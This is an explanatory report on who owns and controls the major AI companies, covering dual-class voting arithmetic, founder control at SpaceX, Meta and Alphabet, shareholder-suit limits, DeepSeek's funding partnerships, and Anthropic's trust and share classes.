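# Ownership, motives and personal conduct of the people who control AI companies

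## Who owns and runs the leading AI companies

A small group of founders and investors controls the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Six companies matter most. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, owns xAI, which makes Grok. Alphabet owns Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, also trains its own models and lets anyone download them.

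Until June 2026, the public could buy shares in only two of the six companies, Alphabet and Meta. SpaceX listed that month and raised $75 billion. Anthropic followed on November 19 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Ordinary shareholders cannot replace the people in charge at any of the six, even if they all vote together.

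### Four meanings of "own"

A person who owns a company may have any of four things: an economic stake (a claim on the profits and on the price if someone buys the company), votes at shareholder meetings, seats on the board of directors or the right to fill them, and day-to-day command of the staff. A shopkeeper has all four. In large companies they are divided among different people, and in some AI companies they are divided more than usual.

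Millbrook, an invented company, sells translation software and has 100 shares. Ruth, an investor, paid for 60 of them, but her shares carry no votes. Omar, the founder, has kept five, with special rights that give him 55% of the votes. The staff own the remaining 35 shares and have the other 45% of the votes. A charity holds one extra share that pays nothing and only lets it appoint three of the five directors. Omar's votes decide the other two. Ines, the chief executive, owns no shares.

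Now a rival offers $100 million for Millbrook. Ines can negotiate, but the board has to approve the deal, so the charity's three directors can stop it. If they approve, the shareholders vote, and Omar can stop it alone. Ruth would receive $60 million from the sale but has no say in it. Day to day, Ines decides what the software does and when to release it. The charity's directors can dismiss her if they dislike her decisions, and Omar can't use his votes to prevent it.

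Anthropic looks a good deal like Millbrook. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) names those two companies as its largest outside shareholders and reports that their shares generally carry no votes. The seven co-founders each held about 240 million shares before the listing, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they owned roughly 10% of the company, according to the article's Brazilian edition, *Fundadores da Anthropic já têm fortuna de US$ 14 bi cada* (2026). Yet the founders have just over half of the general votes, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Unlike Ines, who had only her job, chief executive Dario Amodei is also a founder and a director, so he has shares, votes and a board seat as well.

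### What a board does, and for whom

A board of directors is a group of perhaps five to fifteen people who meet several times a year. They appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and they set that person's pay. They also approve the largest deals and oversee the accounts and the main risks, but they do not manage the staff. Shareholders normally elect the directors and vote on a few other matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. Their votes therefore give them power over the board, which has power over the chief executive, but either kind of control can fail. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

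Directors and senior officers owe the company fiduciary duties of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. A director who stands to gain privately from a deal should therefore disclose that and stay out of the decision. Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith with no private interest in it, even if it turned out badly. They look much more closely when a director was on both sides of a deal. A board that reads the safety reports and then approves a harmful product therefore faces less risk from a shareholder lawsuit than a board whose chairman secretly owned the supplier.

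Directors of an ordinary corporation must ultimately act for the shareholders' benefit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have a wider duty. Anthropic is one, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, lists what its directors must balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated purpose. That purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's commercial company took the same legal form in October 2025.

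Delaware's statute allows directors to forgo some profit for the sake of other interests, but does little to force them to. It protects directors whose decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A member of the public who thinks Anthropic has neglected humanity's interests cannot sue on those grounds.

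Under the Nasdaq stock exchange's rules, a "controlled company" is a listed company in which one person, group or firm has more than half of the votes for directors. Such a company need not have a majority of independent directors, and it can let insiders sit on the committees that set executives' pay and pick board candidates. It must still have an independent audit committee. SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus from June 2026, that it would be a controlled company and intended to use the exemptions.

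Anthropic is also a controlled company, because its founders hold 50.1% of the general votes. The term can mislead here, since those votes elect only a minority of the board.

### The six companies compared

The table is current as of December 5, 2026, except for the shareholder details for Alphabet and Meta, which date from 2025. Anthropic's percentages are projections from its preliminary prospectus.

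| Company | Legal form | Chief executive | Who elects the board | Largest holders | Listed or private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Sam Altman | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director | Microsoft, about 27%, and the Foundation, 26% (October 2025) | Private |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | Dario Amodei | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the founders' votes decide the other three | Amazon, 14.7%; Google, 13.7%; the seven founders, about 10% before the listing | Listed, November 2026 |
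| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Texas corporation | Elon Musk | Shareholders, with Musk holding about 82% of the votes | Elon Musk, about 42% of the equity in an April 2026 draft | Listed, June 2026 |
| Alphabet | Delaware corporation | Sundar Pichai | Shareholders, with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin holding a majority of the votes | Page, Brin and large fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock | Listed, 2004 |
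| Meta | Delaware corporation | Mark Zuckerberg | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding a majority of the votes | Zuckerberg and large fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock | Listed, 2012 |
| DeepSeek | Chinese limited company | Liang Wenfeng | Shareholders, with Liang in control | Liang; Tencent and the battery maker CATL are the leading outside investors | Private |

Musk is chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman of SpaceX. Fortune (2026) put his share of the votes after the offering at roughly 82.4%, enough to elect or remove a majority of the board by himself. The final prospectus has the same figure, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). Other reports give different figures, all of them majorities, because the terms changed as the sale approached. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders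 retain dominant voting control* (2026) gave 79% of the votes in April, against 42% of the equity, and Semafor later gave 85%.

One person can therefore decide how much of SpaceX's money goes into AI, because the other shareholders can object but don't have enough votes to block the decision. Semafor reported that SpaceX's satellite arm made an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion last year, while its AI arm, which includes Grok and the social network X, lost $1.2 billion.

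Sundar Pichai runs Alphabet, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who gave up their executive posts in 2019, have enough votes to replace him. Alphabet also owns a stake in Anthropic, one of its main competitors, through Google, so Page and Brin profit if Anthropic does well.

OpenAI was going to be the third big listing of 2026. In June, when investors valued it at $852 billion, it announced that it had filed confidentially to go public (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). A confidential filing lets a company show the regulator its draft prospectus before the public sees it, and does not commit the company to selling shares. In September Altman put the sale off, telling an interviewer, "I would say not 2026." He said the reason was the work still to do on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*; Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO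 amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). A company has to publish its major shareholders and their votes when it lists. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know less about its ownership than about Anthropic's or SpaceX's.

### DeepSeek and the man behind the partnerships

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had already built (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). DeepSeek took no outside capital for three years, then raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026. Liang led that round himself, which kept him in control, and repeatedly told investors that he remained committed to artificial general intelligence (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A second round in October raised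 nearly $16 billion from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*).

*DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (Liu, 2026) uses company records that surfaced in November to trace how Liang could raise so much money without giving up control. The second-round investors hold their DeepSeek shares indirectly. Thirty-one of them put money into Hangzhou Chengyan, a limited partnership that became a DeepSeek shareholder. Limited partners supply money and share the gains, while a general partner makes the decisions. Hangzhou Chengyan's general partner is a small consulting company, and Liang owns 99% of it. The same company is the general partner of the vehicle that Chinese investors used in the first round.

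Each backer got only a small stake in DeepSeek. Press reports that Liu cites put the second round at about 105.5 billion yuan and the company's value afterwards at about 615.5 billion, so the new money bought roughly 17% of the company. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by about 21%, which implies almost the same share for the new partnership if it took up the whole increase. Tencent, which owns WeChat, and CATL each supplied 9.57% of the partnership's capital, so each got about 1.6% of DeepSeek in this round. They hold these stakes through the partnership, which Liang runs.

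State-owned investors reportedly supplied 27% of the round, with a subsidiary of China Mobile among the larger contributors. By the same arithmetic, they own between 4% and 5% of the company, which is too little for control by any ordinary measure. The Chinese government still has power over DeepSeek because it can regulate the company without owning any of it. DeepSeek has not commented on the amounts. It hired a finance chief in September, and Liu reports market talk that it will file for a Shanghai listing around the end of 2026, though Liang used to say that he was in no hurry to list.

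### Founders, backers and suppliers

The billionaires who control AI companies make their money in different ways, so their interests differ. Musk, Zuckerberg, Liang and the Amodeis run companies they founded. Their wealth is mostly stock in those companies, and it can change very fast. Lichtenberg valued each Anthropic founder's holding at $14 billion in October, and if the company were worth $2 trillion, each holding would be worth about $29 billion. Page and Brin are also founders, but they have kept their voting power while letting others run the company.

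Backers supply capital and hope their shares will rise. Masayoshi Son's SoftBank backs OpenAI, and Tencent backs DeepSeek. A backer may invest in several companies at once and can often profit whoever is chief executive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, counts such investors among those who gain most from the listing, along with the founders and early employees.

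Suppliers sell AI companies chips and computing power. Jensen Huang's Nvidia earns money whenever an AI company buys more processors, whether or not that company ever makes a profit. Suppliers now also invest in their customers. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, according to Caproasia. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic acknowledges that three of its investors, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also buy its products, help to sell them and compete with it.

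The people who run the six companies seem to have some room to choose. Altman postponed a share sale in the same half-year in which Musk and the Amodeis went ahead with theirs. Still, anyone in charge might make many of the same decisions, because the companies want the same customers and the same scarce engineers, and most of them buy the same chips.

When voting power is spread among many shareholders, they can remove a leader whose judgment or conduct costs them money. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, told SpaceX in June that buyers of its public shares would have "little or no voice in the governance of the Company" (CII 2026). At Anthropic, a lot depends on five trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing them was "a gamble of sorts on the character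 of those individuals". The same could be said of relying on Musk, Zuckerberg or Liang, though each of those gambles is on one person.

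## How founders keep the votes after selling the shares

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June 2026 listing, and the total grew to about $86 billion when the banks running the sale used an option to buy more shares. Even so, Elon Musk's share of the votes fell by less than one percentage point. SpaceX has a dual-class structure, with two classes of stock that carry different voting rights. Outsiders bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while most of Musk's are supervoting Class B shares, which carry ten. Meta and Alphabet use the same ratio.

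### The arithmetic of ten votes a share

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of the stock and each of those shares carries *k* votes, while everyone else's shares carry one. Take the whole stock as 1. The founder then has *ks* votes and the others have 1 − *s*, so the founder's share of the votes is

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

The founder has exactly half the votes when *ks* = 1 − *s*, or *s* = 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share, that is one-eleventh of the stock, or about 9.1%. With twenty votes a share, it is about 4.8%.

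A founder who starts with 30% of the stock has 81% of the votes. Supervoting shares normally turn into ordinary ones when their owner sells them, so the founder loses ten votes for each share sold, and the buyer gains one. A founder who sells down from 30% of the stock to 10% still has 53% of the votes. The control gap, the difference between a person's share of the votes and share of the company's economic value, is widest when the founder has about 24% of the stock and 76% of the votes.

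A company can also guarantee its founders a fixed percentage of the votes, however much stock they own. Anthropic's founders jointly hold one special share that gives them 50.1% of the general vote even if they give away 98% of their stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

### Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX's final prospectus gave Musk 82.4% of the votes, or 82.3% if the banks bought all the extra shares they had an option on, as orthogonal.info reported. SpaceX says the banks did buy them all, so the lower figure applies. Some of the higher figures in the press also count 350 million shares that Musk may buy under stock options but had not yet bought.

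Musk's economic stake is much smaller. He would own about 46% of the stock after the sale, based on the share counts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before the final prospectus. The Standard's *Musk discloses 484pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* gives 48.4%, which includes his options.

Some of the shares in that 46% are not fully his yet. In January 2026 the board granted him one billion restricted Class B shares. He can vote them now, but he keeps them only if SpaceX's market value passes a series of milestones and the company establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. These shares and an earlier restricted grant carry about a fifth of all SpaceX votes. Without them, he would still have a majority, with roughly 78% of the votes.

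Musk would control the board even without a majority of all the votes. As long as any Class B shares exist, their holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. Musk owns 91.6% of the Class B shares, and Class B holders can act by written consent without a meeting or notice, so he could replace the other four Class B directors in an afternoon.

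This second right would matter if Musk sold most of his stock. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them, he would need about 12% of the company to have a majority of all the votes, but less than 4% to choose five of the eight directors, because that takes only slightly more Class B shares than the others have. He can't sell yet. He promised the banks to keep all his shares for 366 days after the offering, according to the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter that large investors sent to SpaceX on June 9.

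SpaceX's use of the controlled-company exemptions looks modest by comparison. The board counted five of its eight directors as independent, a majority the exchange did not require, although Musk's votes elect every director. SpaceX did use an exemption for the committee that handles pay and board nominations, where it planned to seat Antonio Gracias, an investor it did not count as independent.

### What it would take to remove him

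Under SpaceX's charter, only holders of a majority of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. At most companies, the board can dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority. Any change to the charter that would weaken the Class B holders' rights also needs their approval, so the other shareholders cannot remove this protection on their own.

Musk could still resign, agree to his own removal, or sell so much Class B stock that other holders outnumbered him and took over his power to choose most of the board. His death might not end the arrangement, since Class B shares keep their ten votes when they pass to family members and certain trusts. A court can also bar a person from serving as an officer or director of any listed company after some kinds of securities fraud. Buyers of Class A shares can't bring about any of these outcomes with their votes.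 They can sell, and some evidently did. The Standard reported that the shares fell nearly 33% through the end of July before recovering part of the loss in August.

### Texas limits on shareholder suits

A shareholder who can't outvote a controller can sometimes sue. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually because its directors don't want to sue themselves or the person who chose them, and any damages go to the company. In Delaware, a very small holding is enough. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he challenged Musk's 2018 pay package. A Delaware judge cancelled the package in January 2024, and the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025.

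SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. A 2025 Texas statute lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3%, that shareholders must hold, alone or together, to bring a derivative suit. SpaceX chose the full 3%, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. A shareholder who wanted to sue over a deal like the February 2026 purchase of xAI, when Musk controlled both companies, would have to join with some of the largest funds in the world. At Anthropic, $2 million of stock is enough to sue over how the directors balance profit against the public interest.

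Those who reached 3% would have a hard case to prove. Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interest. A plaintiff must rebut at least one of the law's presumptions and also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's legal powers or a knowing violation of law. A director might have favored Musk out of weakness or friendship without doing any of these things.

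SpaceX's bylaws also limit where and how shareholders can sue. Shareholders must take their disputes to the Texas Business Court. If another court refuses to send a case there, it goes to private arbitration in Houston. Shareholders waive their right to a jury, and they may not join a class action unless the company agrees. The class action limit matters most to small shareholders, whose individual losses rarely justify the cost of a lawyer.

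Courts may strike down some of these provisions. Federal law gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over suits under the Securities Exchange Act, the main statute against fraud in share trading. SpaceX told investors that shareholders can waive the right to bring those suits in federal court, but that its position is "untested". The 3% threshold for derivative suits has more legal support so far, because a federal district court upheld a similar rule at another Texas company.

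Shareholders who only want to put a question to a vote face a similar barrier. They need 3% of the voting shares, held for at least six months, and must solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. SpaceX acknowledged that this could make proposals "impracticable". The rule does not apply to board nominations, but Musk has enough votes to decide board elections himself.

The Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX to drop most of these provisions and also raised a concern about how soon insiders could sell their shares. Insiders often wait 180 days, but SpaceX let many of them begin within two or three months. This shortens the period in which new buyers can sue under a strict federal rule on false statements in a prospectus. They must be able to trace their shares to that offering, which becomes practically impossible once insiders' older shares mix with the new ones in the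 market.

### Zuckerberg at Meta, Page and Brin at Alphabet

In the spring of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13.5% of Meta's stock, nearly all of it in shares with ten votes each. The formula gives him 61% of the votes, which closely matches the figure in that year's proxy statement, the document Meta sends shareholders before its annual meeting. Unlike SpaceX's board, which cannot dismiss Musk as chief executive, Meta's board can dismiss Zuckerberg, but he can replace the directors who try.

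Outside investors have repeatedly proposed giving every Meta share one vote. In 2019, about 83% of the votes cast by outsiders supported the proposal. It failed, as it has every time, because Zuckerberg opposed it. Even if every other shareholder had voted in favor in 2025, the proposal would have received only about 39% of the vote.

The formula needs a correction for Alphabet, which has a third class of stock. Class A shares carry one vote, Class B shares ten, and Class C shares none. Class B makes up 6.9% of the stock and would have 43% of the votes if every other share carried one. But about 45% of the stock is Class C, so Class B has 58.9% of the votes, and the amount of supervoting stock needed for control falls from 9.1% of the company to about 5%.

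The 58.9% belongs to all Class B holders together, though accounts of Alphabet sometimes confuse it with the founders' own share. Larry Page and Sergey Brin had about 52.7% of the votes between them in 2026. Neither has a majority alone, so control of Alphabet depends on the two agreeing, unlike control of SpaceX or Meta. Both were among the ten board candidates in Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026).

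*Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* proposes equalizing Alphabet's votes within about seven years. It is on the website of PRI, an investor network supported by the United Nations. At Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, a proposal for one vote per share received about 31% of the vote. If the Class B holders all opposed it, roughly nine-tenths of the other votes were in favor.

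Lawsuits have had more effect than proposals at both companies. When Google planned to issue its non-voting shares in 2012, shareholders brought a class action, and Google settled by promising compensation if the new shares traded at a discount. They did, and Google paid more than $500 million in 2015. Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced a similar plan in 2016 so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued again, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial. SpaceX's ban on class actions is aimed at suits of this kind.

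### Vision and decay

The best-known defense of founder control is *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani. They argue that a founder may believe in a plan that would earn unusual returns but be unable to prove it to investors, because the evidence doesn't exist yet or can't be shared without helping competitors. Investors who can dismiss the founder may do so in the first bad year and lose the gains they would have made by waiting. A founder with secure control can finish the plan, and all shareholders benefit in proportion to their holdings. Goshen and Hamdani use the example of Henry Ford, who fell out with the investors behind his early car companies before he succeeded with Ford Motor.

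Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, written with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale, notes that critics of dual-class stock often cite Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who warned in 1932 about the separation of ownership from control. Tian argues that Berle and Means feared hired managers who owned no stock and answered to millions of scattered shareholders, and that a founder with a large stake and most of the votes would solve that problem.

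Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel (2017) accept much of this for a young company, but argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that the benefits shrink over time and the drawbacks grow. A founder who was the best person to run the company at 30 may not be at 60, when the technology and the competition have changed. Ford, for example, kept making the Model T until 1927 while General Motors was taking his customers.

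Founders also tend to sell shares as they age, so they bear less of the loss when a decision benefits them but hurts the company. If a decision is worth $1 billion to a founder personally and he owns 46% of the stock, he comes out ahead as long as the company loses less than about $2.2 billion. If he owns 9.1%, he comes out ahead as long as it loses less than about $11 billion. Founders rarely give up their special votes voluntarily for a similar reason. Even when equal voting would raise the company's value, the founder gets only a fraction of the increase and loses all the private advantages of control.

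Tian's point about Berle and Means is fair, but it depends on the founder keeping a large stake. Musk has one today, though nothing in SpaceX's charter requires him to keep it. The condition is less true of Zuckerberg. Goshen and Hamdani would also leave business decisions to the founder only if courts police deals in which the founder takes value from the other shareholders. SpaceX leaves those decisions to Musk but has made such deals much harder to challenge in court.

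Bebchuk and Kastiel's remedy is a sunset provision, a rule that ends special voting rights after a set time or event. They suggest a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, which shareholders unconnected to the founder could vote to extend. The Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX for a seven-year sunset. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2019), in *The Problem of Sunsets*, object that any fixed date is arbitrary and may tempt a founder to act badly as it approaches. They prefer sunsets triggered by events such as the founder's death or a fall in the founder's stake below some minimum.

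SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet set no time limit on shares with extra votes. A rule ending those extra votes seven years after a company goes public would have taken effect at Google in 2011 and at Facebook in 2019. If every share had one vote, Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 61% to about 13.5%, and a determined group of funds could outvote him. Musk's would fall to about 46%, and he might still win most contests because some shareholders never vote. The more important change at SpaceX would be that Class B holders would lose their separate right to choose five directors and to block Musk's removal.

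### What the studies of share value found

*Extreme Governance*, by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick (2010), lists American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders' votes and economic stakes differ in these companies, so researchers can estimate the effect of each separately. Companies were worth more, relative to their assets, when insiders had a larger economic stake, and less when insiders had more votes.

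Founders who expect trouble may insist on more votes, which could explain the link between votes and lower value. To test this, the study also used facts that predict dual-class status but probably don't affect value directly, such as whether a company bears a person's name. The estimates were about the same size but less statistically certain. The evidence that votes and lower value are linked is stronger than the evidence that the votes cause the lower value.

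Later researchers studied how dual-class companies' valuations change with age. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones from their first share sales onward. The dual-class companies began with higher valuations, but the advantage disappeared after about six to nine years. In *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019), Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar decline in data from 1971 to 2015. They also found that older dual-class companies had weaker profit margins, innovation and labor productivity than similar single-class ones.

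The most direct evidence on sunsets came from Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. In 2018 his staff compared 157 dual-class companies that had listed over about fifteen years, some with sunsets and some without. The two groups had similar valuations soon after listing, but seven or more years on, companies with permanent special votes traded at a substantial discount to those with sunsets. The groups of older companies were small, though, and founders who agree to a sunset may differ from those who refuse.

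Defenders of dual-class stock favor figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Lichtenberg reports from Ritter's data that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. So did 41% of all new listings that year, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that, among technology companies listed from 1980 onward, those with dual-class stock outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after their first share sale, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points.

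Ritter's returns cover three years, well within the period when dual-class companies do well, so they conflict with the age studies less than they might seem to. They also don't show that the special votes caused the gains. Founders can demand ten votes a share only when investors are eager to buy into their company, so the better companies may end up with the more unequal shares.

SpaceX is hard to place in this evidence. Most sunset rules count from the date of listing, which makes it only six months old, but Musk has run it since 2002. Meta and Alphabet are well past the age at which the average advantage fades, but both are among the most valuable companies in the world. An average over hundreds of companies, many of them family newspapers and cable operators, is a weak guide to any one of these three.

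### Harm to people who own no shares

All these studies measure effects on shareholders. A company's market value reflects harm to other people only to the extent that investors expect the harm to cost the company money, through fines, damages or lost customers. If an AI company releases a model that helps criminals and never pays for the harm, its share price may not fall.

It is also unclear whether founder control makes a company more or less careful about safety. A founder with secure votes can delay a profitable product because it seems dangerous, and shareholders can't dismiss him for it. He can also release a dangerous product over their objections. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to compare accidents, legal violations or safety spending, rather than valuations, at dual-class and single-class companies.

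In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales (2017) studied the chemical company DuPont, which for years released a toxic chemical used in making Teflon. The pollution eventually cost DuPont around a billion dollars. Using internal documents released in litigation, Shapira and Zingales concluded that polluting had been a rational choice for the company, given reasonable odds of getting caught, even though preventing the pollution would have cost less than the harm it did to society. They considered whether a failure of corporate governance explained the decision and ruled it out. DuPont had no controlling founder, and its common shares carried one vote each.

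## How a trust and a nonprofit share control at Anthropic and OpenAI

Shareholders have little financial reason to stop their company from doing harm that it never pays for. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to deal with this by letting a body with a public purpose choose directors. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Neither body runs the business, so its influence depends on what the directors find out and are willing to do about it.

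### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, sets out five classes of common stock. Classes F and T have one share each.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary holders | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
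| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

If a partner sells Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain one vote each. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Even if both sold everything, the founders would keep their majority, because the same 49.9% of the vote would only be split among more shares.

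The founders had no extra votes before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the new class of shares. The single Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei and their co-founders Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. They decide by majority how to vote it.

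If they can't, the share's votes follow the split among Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders vote 60 to 40 against a proposal, the Class F votes split the same way and the proposal fails by that margin. Seven people always reach a majority on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, so a deadlock is more likely once an even number of founders remain.

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. Until then, the founders who remain hold the same 50.1%, even if some leave. With three left, any two could decide how to vote the share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI* reports that after the share disappears, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. Companies once used such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, since a new majority shareholder needs more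 than one annual meeting to replace most of the directors.

### Two percent of the stock and half of the votes

Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into a fund for charitable and mission-related spending. Lichtenberg estimated that this was about 5% of the company, so there are about 16.9 billion shares in total. Seven founders with about 240 million each own 1.68 billion, or 9.9%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Together they would then own 336 million shares, or 2.0% of the company, and the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote. The gap between that share's percentage of the vote and the founders' percentage of the stock would grow from 40 points to 48. Under an ordinary dual-class structure, founders with 2% of the stock would need 49 votes per share to have half the votes.

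If "about 5%" means 4.5% to 5.5%, the founders own 8.9% to 10.9% now and would own 1.8% to 2.2% after their gifts. The November share sale also created roughly 1.4 billion new shares, judging by the $83 offer price and the sums Zinner reports. If Lichtenberg's 5% describes the company before the sale, the founders own 9.2% after it and would keep 1.8% after their gifts. The final prospectus kept their voting percentage at 50.1%.

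The founders have somewhat more than 50.1% of the general vote, because they also own Class A shares. Amazon, Google and the charitable fund hold about a third of the company in Class N shares, so at most two-thirds is in Class A. The founders' 9% or 10% of the company therefore gives them at least a seventh of the Class A votes, which adds at least seven percentage points to their share of the general vote. If they all voted the same way, they would have about 57%.

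They would lose most of those seven points if they gave away 80% of their stock, unless they kept the right to vote the donated shares. Dario Amodei already votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

### What the trustees can do

The trust has five seats, one of them vacant. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

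Before the trustees appoint a new trustee, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic who is its president and chairs its board, sits on that committee. KSL reported that she can do so because Anthropic uses its exemption as a controlled company. She therefore learns the names of future trustees in advance, although only the trustees vote on them.

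The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Their main power is to elect and remove four of the seven directors. Filling one of those four seats requires an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own.

A vacancy on the board matters even more. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed who held each seat in early October. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi, held the other three.

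Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but if its three directors had all voted against the other three, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have decided the matter. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so all four of the trust's seats were filled for a few weeks at most before Kreps left.

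### Who can override the trust

The charter that loops examined had no provision for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required a supermajority of several classes of shareholders and the trust's own consent. Any provision for shareholders to override the trustees therefore had to be in the separate trust agreement. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power.

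Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the new documents that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares carry votes on changes to specified protections and on little else. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they would need other holders to reach a supermajority, and the other holders could not reach even a simple majority without the founders. Outside investors who thought the trust was costing them money would have to persuade the founders first.

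The employees' vote could protect the trust, because many people joined Anthropic for its stated mission and might refuse to weaken it. But they could also side with management, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 when they revolted against the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman and got him reinstated. Anthropic's employees also own stock, so if the trust delayed a valuable product, it would delay their gains too.

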